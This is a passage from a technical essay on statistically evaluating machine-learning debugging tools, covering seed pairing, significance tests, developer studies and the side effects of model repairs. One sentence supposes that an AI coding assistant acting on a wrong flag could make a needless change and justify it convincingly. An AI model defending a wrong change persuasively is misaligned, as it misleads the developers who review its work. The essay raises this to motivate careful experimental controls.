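where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations in the two arms and ρ is the correlation between their accuracies across seeds. In the running example, a correlation of 0.5 would lower the standard deviation of the difference from 0.71 to 0.5 points. The formula for *n* would then give 6 pairs instead of 11, though with so few pairs about eight would be safer. Pairing saves nothing at zero correlation and makes the estimate worse at negative correlation.

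Sharma found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 in a simulated economy, where the seed also determines the conditions that the competing policies face. In a classifier experiment, sharing a seed may give the two arms much less in common. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but a repair can change how the program uses them. If the repair adds a layer or deletes 1,000 training examples, the program may draw different starting weights or put the examples in a different order, in which case the runs share a seed but are not effectively paired. Correcting labels in place or changing the learning rate usually leaves the starting weights and the order unchanged.

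Two training runs that share a seed may still diverge. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that small changes to the starting weights lead to large changes in the final ones. Knopov and Shvai reanalysed an experiment in which two training methods had used the same two seeds. The correlation between the methods' outputs was 0.878 when the seeds matched and 0.876 when they didn't, so sharing seeds barely increased it.

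Sharing seeds is still a sensible default because it takes little effort, but an experimenter shouldn't plan for fewer runs until a pilot has shown a positive correlation.

### Wilcoxon's test, effect sizes and intervals

Failed runs make averages unreliable, so many researchers use Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. The experimenter calculates the difference in accuracy within each pair, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the repair has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the positive ranks should add up to about half the total of all the ranks. A failed run has a limited effect on the result because its difference can get no more than the top rank, however low its accuracy.

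Wilcoxon's test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, because five differences all have the same sign by chance in 2 of 32 cases, or 6.25%. In the label-swap experiment, removing the flagged examples from CIFAR-10H improved all five runs, but five runs are too few for the gain to be significant under this test. A paired t-test, which assumes that the differences follow a bell curve, can reach the 5% level with five pairs. Based on the rounded changes given earlier, removing the flagged examples gained 0.28 points more than removing random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.5 points.

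*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a paired bootstrap for experiments with about three seeds. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing samples from the measured values. With three values, it understates the variance of their mean by a third, so it can't replace more runs.

A significant gain may be too small to matter. Kim and colleagues count GPT-4's repair of one real program as significant, but it raised accuracy only from 66% to 68%, while the reference fix reaches 75%. Some papers therefore report an effect size such as Cohen's *d*, the gain divided by the standard deviation between runs. In the running example, *d* is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, which is conventionally large. But *d* measures how easy a gain is to detect and has little to do with its value to a user. Kim and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for *d* when they checked whether alternative repairs beat the reference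 fix, and a gain of 0.05 points would meet that threshold on a program whose standard deviation between runs is 0.1 points.

An interval in percentage points is more informative. In the invented comparison of control arms, the averages were 90.6% with the repair and 90.3% after retraining without it. With 11 runs per arm, the 95% interval for the gain attributable to the repair is −0.1 to 0.7 points, so the repair might not help at all or might account for the whole gain the developer saw. With 44 runs per arm, the interval is 0.1 to 0.5 points.

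An interval also prevents readers from mistaking "not significant" for "no difference". To show that a repair makes no practical difference, Knopov and Shvai choose in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and accept equality only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.3 points, the running example would need 48 runs per arm, even if the two programs were exactly equal.

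### Twenty seeds on one defect are one case

More runs make the gain from one repair more certain, but they don't show how the tool would do on another defect. Suppose the true gain varies between defects with a standard deviation of τ. An experimenter who tests *K* defects with *n* runs per arm gets a mean gain with a variance of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{K}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{Kn}$$

More runs shrink only the second term. With a single defect, τ² remains in full whether the experimenter uses two seeds or two thousand.

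On 15 faulty programs, AutoTrainer came out 12.1 points lower than random search. Each method ran ten times on each program. If those 150 runs per method counted as independent cases, the published means and standard deviations would put the difference at about four standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly explain.

But the difference between the methods varies widely across programs, from 56 points in AutoTrainer's favour to 85 points against it. Counting each program as one observation, the 95% interval for the mean difference is about −31 to +6 points. Wilcoxon's test also shows no clear difference. The ranks of the six programs on which AutoTrainer did better add up to 37.5, and those of the other nine to 82.5. If the methods were equally good, an imbalance at least this large would occur about one time in five. The experiment therefore does not establish which method would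 do better on other programs of this kind. Even unlimited further runs on the same 15 programs would lower the standard error only from 8.6 to about 8.5 points.

Even 15 may be too high a count, because seven of the programs are versions of the same news classifier. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* sensibly applies Wilcoxon's test to its 22 combinations of dataset and model instead of its 110 runs. All 22 combinations improved, so the p-value is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest possible with 22 cases. But many of the combinations use the same images with different wrong labels, so they aren't 22 independent cases either.

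Averaging over kinds of defect can also hide a pattern. The same paper describes its audit and confident learning as equally good after retraining (p = 0.70 over 11 datasets), although confident learning did better on real errors and the audit mostly did better on random ones. A developer with human-made labels would learn more from the separate results for each kind of error than from the combined test.

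An experimenter can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. *Memory or a Clock?* separates variation between seeds from variation between the maps its agents play on. If both agents play the same maps, map difficulty cancels out of the comparison, but the conclusion covers only those maps. Similarly, many runs on a fixed benchmark can show that a tool helps with the defects in that benchmark.

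### Many flags and many repairs

Suppose a tool raises 40 flags on one program, and the developer repairs and tests each one separately at the 5% significance level. If all 40 flags are false and the repairs do nothing, about two tests will still show a significant change, and one of those changes will probably be a gain. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 87%.

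The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each repair needs a p-value of 0.125% or less. For a gain of 0.6 points, this raises the number of runs per arm from 11 to 23. With a shared control arm, testing the 40 repairs would take 943 runs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/40, and accepts that repair and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted repairs should then be false discoveries. This suits a developer who can tolerate a few useless changes, while the Bonferroni correction is better if a single false claim would be a serious problem.

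Kim and colleagues tested each repair method on up to 30 programs at the 5% significance level, apparently without correcting for multiple comparisons. Chance alone would produce about one or two significant results per method, so it can't explain random search's 17 or GPT-4's 28. It could explain any single success, which matters when someone cites one program as an example of what a tool can do.

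Choosing the best of several repairs creates a similar problem even if nobody runs a significance test. Suppose the developer in the running example tried five useless repairs, trained each once and kept the best. The highest of five draws from a bell curve averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best repair would appear to gain 0.58 points on average, almost exactly the gain in the example. With 20 useless repairs, the average apparent gain would be 0.93 points.

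*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* shows that a lucky seed's advantage may barely carry over to other test data. Its CIFAR-10 networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But when the researchers split the test data in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one part beat the average of all runs by only 0.02 percentage points on the other.

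Scoring the winning model on new test items removes the luck that came from the old items and the effects of reusing one test set, but not the luck of a seed that happened to produce a better model. To remove that too, the developer has to train the program again with new seeds, both with and without the chosen repair, and leave the runs used to choose the repair out of the final comparison.

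## Experiments with developers

Automatic repair shows how much a flag can improve a model if someone acts on it correctly. To do that, a developer has to notice the flag among other messages, believe it, understand what it refers to and choose a sound repair. Suppose a correct repair gains 0.6 points, as in the running example. If 90% of developers notice the flag, 70% of those believe it and 60% of those choose a repair that works, 38% of developers get the gain, and the average gain is about 0.2 points. The average will be lower if some of the other developers make changes that reduce accuracy.

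Automatic repair can also make a tool look worse than it is, because a developer may ignore a false flag that a script would act on, or use a vague one as a hint about where to look. Testing whether a tool helps developers therefore requires an experiment in which they use it.

### Designing the comparison

The simplest design randomly assigns developers to work with or without the tool. But debugging skill varies widely, so in small groups a few strong programmers can decide the result. A crossover design reduces this problem by having every developer work both with and without the tool, on different programs. With two programs, a balanced crossover needs four groups.

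| Group | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Program A with the tool | Program B without it |
| 2 | Program A without the tool | Program B with it |
| 3 | Program B with the tool | Program A without it |
| 4 | Program B without the tool | Program A with it |

If the groups are equal in size, differences in difficulty between the programs cancel out, and so do the effects of ordinary practice and tiredness, but the effect of what developers learn from the tool does not. A developer who has just read a warning about learning rates will probably check the learning rate in the next program too. Groups 1 and 3 therefore do better without the tool than they otherwise would, which makes the tool's benefit look smaller. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the groups on the first task alone.

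*Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025) extends the design to three ways of choosing among automatically generated repairs for ordinary software. Each participant worked on three of four bugs, using a different method for each, in random order, with up to 20 minutes per bug. Seven people tried each combination of bug and method.

Both arms should get the same faulty models, the same computers and enough time for a few retraining runs. Developers will know whether they have the tool, but they needn't know what result the experimenters expect. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) told its volunteers only that the study concerned program verification.

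The experimenter should record which defects each developer found and could explain, which repairs were correct, and how long each developer took, because a single outcome would not show where developers got stuck. The experimenter can then retrain every submitted program with several new seeds and measure accuracy on test data that no participant has seen. Developers who had the tool but ignored it still belong in the tool group, because a tool can fail by being ignored.

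### UMLAUT

Schoop, Huang and Hartmann (2021) tested their tool, UMLAUT, in a balanced crossover with 15 participants. Fourteen were graduate students, and all knew some machine learning but were not experts. UMLAUT shows warnings on a web page beside the training curves, with explanations and often code to copy.

The participants debugged two versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, each under 35 lines long and with three seeded bugs. One version lacked the final softmax, left its images unscaled and had a dropout rate of 0.8, so training randomly switched off 80% of a layer's units at each step. The other had a learning rate of −1,000 instead of 0.001, no activation functions between its layers, and validation images that were also in the training data. Both programs ran without an error message. Participants had 15 minutes for each and could search the web.

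With UMLAUT, participants found an average of 2.8 of the three bugs and fixed 2.5. Without it, they found 1.8 and fixed 1.5. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.004). Nearly all of the benefit came from finding more bugs, since participants fixed 89% of the bugs they found with the tool and 83% of those found without it.

Schoop and colleagues did not use final accuracy as an outcome. They told participants that a bug-free version could reach 77% accuracy, but that maximising accuracy was not their goal. Counting bugs has the advantage of giving credit for removing the overlap between the training and validation images, which makes the validation score more trustworthy but does not necessarily improve the model. But the count treats all bugs as equally important. The missing softmax kept accuracy at the level of guessing, whereas the other two bugs in that program lowered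 it by at most about 20 and 5 points. If those losses add up, a participant who fixed only the softmax would have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy but received credit for only one of the three bugs.

Measuring accuracy as well would have taken less than five hours, even if all 30 submitted programs were retrained with ten seeds each, because the model trained in under a minute.

The experiment also favoured the tool in two ways. Participants knew that each program contained several bugs, which made the warnings easy to believe, and the seeded bugs were of kinds that UMLAUT checks for. In ordinary work, developers don't know whether anything is wrong, and Wardat and colleagues found that UMLAUT also flags models with no known bugs. The result therefore shows how well novices use warnings that are mostly right.

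The result also reflects the combined effect of the flags, explanations and sample code. A third condition with the same explanations and code but no flags would show how much the detection itself contributed.

### Hints, diagnoses and the missing accuracy measurement

Before repairing a reported bug, a developer usually has to reproduce the failure. *Understanding the Challenges of Reproducing Deep Learning Bugs* (Shah, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Dalhousie University, tested whether hints help with this step. Shah randomly divided 22 participants, ten from universities and twelve from industry, into two groups with similar experience. Each participant tried to reproduce two bugs from Stack Overflow, one easy and one harder. The hints listed the information most likely to matter and the edits most likely to be needed, such as generating input data, and pointed to one sentence in the bug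 report.

The control group reproduced 73% of its bugs and the group with hints 96%. The mean time was about 33 minutes without hints and 25 with them. The percentages imply 16 and 21 successes in 22 attempts per group, a difference of five. Shah fitted a regression that adjusted for experience and profession, and estimated that hints multiplied the odds of success by 22 (p = 0.002). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 8. On those counts, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small tables, gives a p-value of about 0.09, even though it treats each participant's two attempts as independent.

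The hints may also suit these bugs unusually well, because Shah derived the hints from 148 bugs reproduced by hand, and the eight bugs in the experiment came from the same collection. The participants' task ended with reproducing the bug, so it is unknown whether the hints would have led to better repairs or more accurate models.

Later work on the same task replaced the hints with a program that writes code to reproduce the defect. *RepGen* (2026) reports that 27 developers had 23% more success with its help and needed 57% less time. This experiment also measured whether developers could reproduce defects, not whether they could repair them.

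Jahan and colleagues tested whether DEFault++, their diagnosis tool for transformers, helps people choose repairs. Twenty-one participants read about four real faults and selected a repair for each. They had a description, logs and measurements for all four faults, and DEFault++'s diagnosis for two. Participants chose correctly in 35 of 42 answers (83.3%) with the diagnosis and 24 of 42 (57.1%) without it.

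The diagnosis identified the right part of the transformer in all four cases but the wrong cause within that part in three. A partly wrong diagnosis can apparently still help, perhaps because it shows the developer where to look. This matters for DEFault++ because, in a separate test, it found the right part for eight of 11 real faults but the right cause for only four. However, participants chose a repair from several options, which is easier than writing one. If only one option concerned the flagged part, the diagnosis would have revealed the answer. Nobody carried out the repairs, and participants reported their own times.

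A complete experiment must also retrain a model based on what people decided. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes a suitable setting. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people can understand and then classifies an item from those concepts. In six sessions, computer science graduate students marked concepts that they thought the model should not rely on. A developer can then remove those concepts and retrain the model. An experimenter could retrain once for each participant's choices and compare the results with those from removing the same number of concepts at random.

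### Two conclusions about fault localisation

Researchers have studied debugging tools for ordinary software for longer than those for machine learning. They disagree about tools that rank a program's lines by how likely each is to contain a defect. The best-known sceptical study is Parnin and Orso's *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011). Xia, Bao and colleagues describe it and report their own experiment in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*.

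Parnin and Orso report giving students one bug in each of two small programs, a Tetris game and a tool for reading XML files. Some students had a ranked list of suspect lines from Tarantula, a method published in 2002, and the others had no such tool. They found no strong evidence that the list made debugging faster. In a further experiment with ten students, they moved the faulty line from 83rd place to 16th in the list for one program, and from 7th to 35th in the list for the other. Neither change had a significant effect.

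Xia and colleagues recruited 36 professionals with three to four years of experience and gave each four of 16 real bugs from Defects4J. They made the lists of suspect lines themselves rather than using an existing tool, placing the faulty line at random among the first five for an "accurate" tool and between sixth and tenth for a "mediocre" one. Participants weren't told which kind of list they had.

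| Group | Bugs fixed | Mean time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate list | 47 of 48 | 11.4 minutes |
| Mediocre list | 45 of 48 | 16.4 minutes |
| No list | 37 of 48 | 26.5 minutes |

The times leave out failed attempts. Since most of the failures were in the group without a list, the table probably understates how much time the lists saved. In one program, a division of two whole numbers discarded the fractional part. All three people without a list failed to fix it, because the program was full of arithmetic and any of it could have been at fault. The three with the accurate list fixed it in 7 to 16 minutes.

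Part of the disagreement is statistical. An experiment with two bugs and groups of five can reveal only very large effects, and Parnin and Orso did see debugging take longer when the faulty line dropped from 7th to 35th place in the ranking.

Xia and colleagues observed that 18 of the 24 participants with a list checked the first five lines in order, but only eight continued in order to the sixth. If students behave similarly, few of Parnin and Orso's participants would have reached the faulty line, whether it was 83rd or 16th on the list.

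The largest difference is probably the quality of the lists. Xia and colleagues knew where each fault was and made sure it appeared in the top ten. Real tools can't guarantee that, especially when they have only the tests that existed before the bug report, as Chen and colleagues found. Xia and colleagues also selected bugs that were neither very easy nor very hard, where a hint can help most. They filled the rest of each list with random lines that the tests had executed, which may be easier to dismiss than a real tool's mistakes.

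The two conclusions are therefore compatible. A list that reliably has the fault near the top helps professionals, and Parnin and Orso's students had no such list. So for a tool that diagnoses machine-learning models, improving the first few flags may matter more to developers than finding more defects further down the list.

### What false alarms do to professionals

In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) watched 17 Microsoft developers use an AI tool in their code editor to look for security vulnerabilities in their own projects. On a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, 80% of the tool's alerts had been correct. The developers commented on 51 alerts in detail and considered only 18% of them useful and free of significant problems.

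About half of the alerts were wrong because the tool lacked context. For instance, it warned that an attacker could change a web address, but the address came from an internal database. In another 31%, the tool flagged harmless code as a dangerous pattern. Steenhoek and colleagues point out that the benchmark was in Python, but most participants wrote C# or TypeScript.

The rarity of vulnerable functions in real projects is another likely cause. If half of the functions in a benchmark are vulnerable, a detector with this one's 80% precision and 32% recall wrongly flags 8% of the sound functions. In a project where only 1% of functions are vulnerable, the same detector would have a precision of about 4%. The same arithmetic applies to a model-debugging tool whose benchmark consists largely of faulty programs.

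An alert can also be correct but not useful. One developer agreed that a warning about a key file described a real vulnerability but dismissed it because anyone who could read that file could read all the password files too. Similarly, developers rejected 21% of the suggested repairs because the repairs didn't fit the project, for example by adding new checking code where the project already had its own.

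Thirty percent of the participants said they lost trust in the tool after frequent false alarms. Only 53% said they trusted its alerts, although 59% would have kept using it. Some of Xia and colleagues' participants reacted the same way to the mediocre list. One checked the first few lines, found nothing wrong and stopped using the tool, although the faulty line was always among the ten listed.

Steenhoek and colleagues had no control group, so their study can't show whether the tool helped developers find more vulnerabilities, or whether distrust made them reject correct alerts. An experimenter could measure the effect of distrust by showing one group several false alarms and then a correct alert, showing another group only the correct alert, and comparing how many people in each group act on it.

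### Overreliance

Developers can also over-rely on a tool, which means following it when their own judgement would have led to a better result. Overreliant developers either make a change because of a wrong flag or overlook a defect because the tool didn't flag it.

To measure the first form, the experiment needs a group of developers who see plausible but wrong flags. These are best taken from the tool's own false alarms, since invented ones may be too easy to reject. Suppose a flag wrongly identifies the learning rate as the defect. If 40% of this group change the learning rate, compared with 15% of developers without the tool, the flag caused the change in about 25% of the group. The experimenter should also compare final accuracy, because a needless change may do no harm, and should tell participants afterwards that the flags were wrong.

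Such a group makes it possible to estimate how accurate a tool must be to help at all. Suppose 50% of developers repair a model correctly without the tool, 80% with a correct flag and 35% with a wrong one. If a share *p* of the flags are correct, the expected success rate with the tool is

$$0.80\,p+0.35\,(1-p)$$

which exceeds 50% only if more than a third of the flags are correct. DeepFD's precision in the comparison by Kim and colleagues was 0.19 against the reference fixes and about 0.4 when alternative repairs also counted. At those values, the success rates would be 44% and 53%, so the tool could do harm or a little good depending on which repairs count as correct.

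The calculation assumes that developers react to each flag separately. In practice, developers who see many wrong flags stop following flags altogether, which reduces both the harm from wrong flags and the benefit from correct ones. The experiment should therefore mix wrong and correct flags in about the proportion the tool produces in ordinary use.

The second form requires a defect that the tool misses. If developers with the tool find that defect less often than developers without it, the lack of a warning has misled them. One participant in the UMLAUT experiment called this "Autograder-driven development". With the tool, the participant was less likely to examine the parts it hadn't flagged, but without it had to read the whole program. The experiment couldn't measure this effect because it seeded only bugs that the tool could flag.

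In the other experiments, the output was only partly wrong. The mediocre lists began with at least five correct lines but always included the faulty one, and DEFault++ identified the right part of the transformer even when it gave the wrong cause. Neither shows what developers do when a diagnosis points to the wrong place.

### Developers who already have an AI assistant

When UMLAUT's participants worked without the tool in 2021, they read the code, used an editor with autocomplete and searched the web. A developer in 2026 can ask a coding agent, which would probably find most of the six seeded bugs just by reading 35 lines of code. UMLAUT's advantage of one more fixed bug per program may therefore be smaller today.

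Banning AI assistants from the experiment would preserve the older comparison. The instructions in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* barred one group from using any AI tool and both groups from using search engines or any website other than a tutorial. This suits a study of what AI contributes, but a study of a defect-detection tool should give both groups the assistant if developers would have it in ordinary work.

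A fuller design compares four groups of developers: those with neither aid, the tool alone, the assistant alone, and both. Suppose these groups repair 50%, 75%, 80% and 85% of cases correctly. The tool then adds 25 percentage points for developers without an assistant but only 5 for those with one. The 5-point gain is the relevant figure for a team that already pays for an assistant.

A specialised tool may still add something. On 106 real bugs, *RepGen* reproduced 80% without human help, while the best of 24 language-model setups reproduced 60%. Jahan and colleagues' participants saw logs and measurements in both conditions, and a developer today could give the same material to an AI assistant and ask for the cause. Comparing that answer with the tool's diagnosis would show whether measurements from inside the model provide information the assistant can't infer.

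The experimenter also has to decide who receives the flags. If the assistant receives them, it may repair the defect before the developer has read them, leaving the developer to judge the repair. A wrong flag could lead the assistant to make a needless change, which it might justify convincingly. This design therefore still needs a group with wrong flags, and the experimenter should record whether the developer caught the mistake.

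When developers work with an AI assistant, equal working time is not enough to make the arms comparable, because the assistant can start many training runs while the developer reads. Both arms also need the same limit on computing time and the same version of the assistant throughout the study. Saved conversations and commands would show whether the developer, the assistant or the tool first identified each defect.

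## Harm from acting on a diagnosis

A developer who acts on a tool's diagnosis can raise a model's accuracy and still make the model worse for users. Accuracy is an average over test items, so it can hide the loss of answers that people relied on or worse performance for one group of users. Some repairs also lower accuracy, as three of AutoTrainer's did in the comparison with random search.

### Negative flips

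A negative flip is a test item that the old model got right and the repaired model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that are negative flips. Backward compatibility is the share of items the old model got right that the repaired model gets wrong, so a lower value is better despite the name.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right. After a repair it gains 70 items and loses 50, so its accuracy rises by 2 percentage points to 92%. The 50 lost items are 5% of all items (the negative flip rate), 5.6% of the answers that were correct before the repair, and 62.5% of the 80 errors the model now makes. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls the last share the negative flip impact. It is useful for comparing models of different quality, because the negative flip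 rate can never exceed the new model's error rate and so tends to look low for accurate models.

A new error can do more harm than an old one. Doctors who have used a diagnostic model for years may know which cases it gets wrong and check those themselves, but they have no reason to distrust answers that used to be right. Suppose each newly wrong answer does *w* times as much harm as a corrected one does good. The repair in the example, which corrects 70 answers and makes 50 others wrong, is then worth 70 − 50*w* corrected answers, so it does more harm than good once *w* exceeds 1.4. In the running example, with 260 errors corrected and 200 made, the limit is 1.3.

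Small gains are especially risky. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studies updates to language models, reports more negative flips (examples on which the new model does worse than the old one) when the new model is only slightly better overall. In some cases the rate is above 60%. The highest rates may exaggerate the harm, because on tasks with continuous scores, such as summarising a dialogue, even a slight drop can count as a flip.

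Some flips would happen without any repair. In *Towards regression testing and regression free update* (2025), changing only the random seed produced an average regression rate of 1.53% on three small image datasets. If that is a share of all test items, retraining alone could account for about 150 of the 200 broken answers in the running example. A retrain-only arm would show how many the repair itself caused, although all 200 affect users.

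A model can also get worse on an item it still answers correctly, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which an update makes the model vulnerable to attacks on an item where it used to withstand them.

The damage may even appear in a different model. Large systems pass the output of one model to another, and Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that improving the first model can make the second worse, even after the second is retrained on the new output. They found this in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with stereo cameras. The depth estimator in such a system might become more accurate on roads and walls but less accurate at the edges of pedestrians. Its average error would fall, but the detector would lose the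 depth information most useful for detection.

### Side effects of 16 repair methods

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, presented at the software-engineering conference ICSE in 2026, measured such side effects for 16 methods that try to correct some of a trained model's wrong answers. None of the methods repairs the training program, so the results are only indirect evidence about changes to it, such as a lower learning rate.

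The six model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, often on altered data. The two layer-level methods change selected layers, and the eight neuron-level methods look for the neurons that cause the errors and adjust their weights.

The researchers applied the methods to five image classifiers, ranging from an 8-layer network for handwritten digits to a 249-layer network for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used separate images for the repair, chose the best repaired version on a validation set and measured its performance on a test set. Some earlier evaluations had used test images for the repair itself, which makes a method look better than it is. The researchers ran each method three times on each dataset.

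| Type of method | Relative change in accuracy | Share of errors fixed | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | +0.17% | 14.8% | 1.94% |
| Layer-level | −0.50% | 6.0% | 0.94% |
| Neuron-level | −1.01% | 7.3% | 1.72% |

Model-level methods did best on accuracy, but their average gain is tiny. The individual results average about +0.32%, so the published average may be wrong. The last two columns are easy to misread because one is a percentage of the model's errors and the other is a percentage of all items. If a model has 90% accuracy, fixing 14.8% of its errors corrects only about 1.5% of all items, so breaking 1.94% of all items would lower its accuracy.

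The averages also understate the risk of model-level methods because they leave out the worst failures. If a method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, the researchers marked the result as "corrupted" and gave no figures. This happened in five of the 30 combinations of a model-level method and a dataset, three of them with Editable Training.

The next table gives results for individual repair methods on CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 in which some images are in colour and others are not. The original model classified 65.5% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Attack success measures how often an attacker can make the model fail by slightly altering an image. The unfairness score measures how differently the model treats images with and without colour. Higher values are worse for both measures.

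| Method | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers broken | Relative change in attack success | Relative change in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD (model-level) | +3.28 | 10.1% | +8.7% | +7.0% |
| FSGMix (model-level) | +0.10 | 0.7% | +0.2% | +0.4% |
| Editable Training (model-level) | −0.06 | 19.0% | −24.0% | −1.3% |
| Apricot (model-level) | −0.43 | 2.0% | +1.1% | −0.8% |
| Arachne (neuron-level) | −0.15 | 2.5% | +2.5% | −0.2% |
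| GenMuNN (neuron-level) | 0.00 | 0.0% | +2.8% | 0.0% |

HUDD groups similar failures, picks images like them from the repair data and retrains the model on those images. It had the largest accuracy gain in the table, but the repaired model made about 659 new errors while correcting about 987 old ones, and it was less robust and less fair. A before-and-after test of accuracy would show only the gain. Some of that gain may come from having more labelled images, since none of the 16 methods is a control that adds the same number of images at random.

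Editable Training changes the training objective so that the weights are easier to correct later. It left accuracy almost unchanged, but nearly a fifth of the correct answers became wrong, offset by about as many corrected errors. Robustness improved considerably. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that the method had done very little.

GenMuNN randomly alters suspicious weights and keeps the alterations that help. On CIFAR10S it fixed no errors and broke no answers, yet the measured success of attacks on the model was 2.8% higher. Differences of that size are probably noise, so the table provides little evidence that Apricot or Arachne affected robustness. Attack success increased more with HUDD, and the study reports that HUDD reduced robustness on every dataset, perhaps because it retrains on a small number of failures.

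The same method can help one model and hurt another. Apricot reduced attack success by about 70% for the digit classifier but increased it by 7% for a face classifier. INNER, which adjusts neurons by comparing their activity on right and wrong answers, gave the best results on both datasets used to measure fairness. It reduced the unfairness score by 34% on the face dataset, whose groups are defined by race. But it made 14.6% of the correct answers wrong on CIFAR10S and raised attack success to 99.7% on the digits.

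Relative changes in fairness can also be misleading. One layer-level method, 3M-DNN, increased the face classifier's unfairness by 44%, the largest percentage increase in the study, but the score rose only from 0.020 to 0.029. HUDD's 7% increase on CIFAR10S, from 0.319 to 0.341, was more than twice as large in absolute terms.

No method did best on every measure, and methods that fixed more errors usually broke more correct answers. (One published entry, a negative flip rate of 34.27% for a method called HybridRepair, is probably a misprint for 4.27%, which would fit the reported average.)

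Results were weaker on larger models. Fourteen of the methods produced usable results on the digit classifier, but only nine did on ImageNet. Arachne, which searches for better values of the weights that seem most responsible for errors, fixed 12.7% of the digit classifier's errors and 0.34% of the ImageNet model's. On the 25,000 ImageNet test images, it corrected about 24 wrong answers and made about 28 correct answers wrong. Model size may not be the only cause of the decline, because ImageNet also has far more classes and the researchers often used settings chosen for smaller models.

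Repairs made by developers may be less harmful to robustness, though the evidence is thin. In *Does Fixing Bug Increase Robustness in Deep Learning?*, Pan (2020) classified bug fixes from 321 Stack Overflow posts and judged that 12.5% increased robustness and 2.4% decreased it. The result is preliminary, comes from a student poster, and covers only bugs that developers had already noticed.

Practitioners have similar worries about automatic repair. In *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, You, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 developers. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* cites those interviews for two reasons why companies don't adopt repair methods. Developers lack confidence in evaluations that use different datasets and procedures, and they fear that methods designed to make models more accurate will damage robustness, fairness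 or backward compatibility. The results on CIFAR10S suggest that the second fear is reasonable.

### Deleting rare and difficult examples

A label-error detector may flag a rare but correctly labeled example because the model was trained on too few similar ones. Accuracy can rise even when many of the deleted examples had correct labels, as it did on Food-101N.

Suppose that 2% of a dataset consists of photographs taken at night. The detector flags many of them although their labels are right, and the developer deletes every flagged example and retrains. Accuracy on daytime photographs rises from 90% to 91%, while accuracy at night falls from 80% to 70%. The overall gain is

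$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 10=0.78\ \text{points}$$

so the repair looks successful. If the developer also cleans the test split with the same detector, many of the difficult night photographs disappear from there too, and even a separate score for night photographs may not reveal the loss.

The best evidence on subgroups comes from records about people. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined which records common error detectors flag. Missing values were more frequent for historically disadvantaged groups, but poor data quality was not generally associated with sex, race or age. They also measured the effects of automatic cleaning in more than 26,000 model evaluations on five datasets. In most cases cleaning had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness, but it was more likely to worsen fairness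 than to improve it, especially when the cleaning method was poorly chosen.

Missing values are one way this can happen. If a disadvantaged group has more incomplete records, deleting those records removes more of that group from the training data. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) warns that discarding or filling in incomplete records, which many machine-learning libraries do by default, can have an important effect on fairness. The results for people don't measure how much a label detector harms rare photographs, but they show that fairness can change even when accuracy doesn't.

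### Silencing a symptom

Tools that monitor training detect symptoms, and several causes can produce the same symptom. Suppose some training images contain pixel values a thousand times too large. The gradients explode, and a tool flags them. The developer caps the gradients, training now finishes, and accuracy rises from chance to 88%. The damaged images are still in the data, but the tool no longer flags anything. If the developer had repaired the images instead, accuracy might have reached 91%.

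This kind of mistake is tempting because existing tools often don't do enough to help people understand why a model misbehaves. Zohra and Johnson (2025) reached that conclusion about tools in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, after interviewing four academic researchers who maintain neural networks, one of whom also had industry experience. One interviewee wanted a tool that would respond to a rising test loss by suggesting a lower learning rate, more layers or more data. But if the loss is rising because the model has started to memorise wrong labels, more layers may make the problem worse.

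Another interviewee found that a model was especially poor at identifying names that sounded as if they came from one ethnic group, then added data with many such names and retrained. The developer knew which items were failing and had a plausible explanation for the failures, so the repair was more likely to address the cause. The interviewees were sceptical of fully automatic debugging. One thought a tool could check array shapes but that deeper problems needed a person.

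Repairs to trained weights carry a related risk. Cao and colleagues warned that if the training program has an unsuitable loss function, adjusting the weights may only hide the damage temporarily. The fault returns when someone retrains the model on new data, because retraining discards the adjustment, and by then the developer who made the repair may have left.

A developer can check whether a repair only hid a symptom by correcting the suspected cause and then removing the repair. In the example, the developer would restore the damaged images and train without the cap on gradients. If the gradients no longer explode, the damaged images were probably the cause.

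### When a flag is worth acting on

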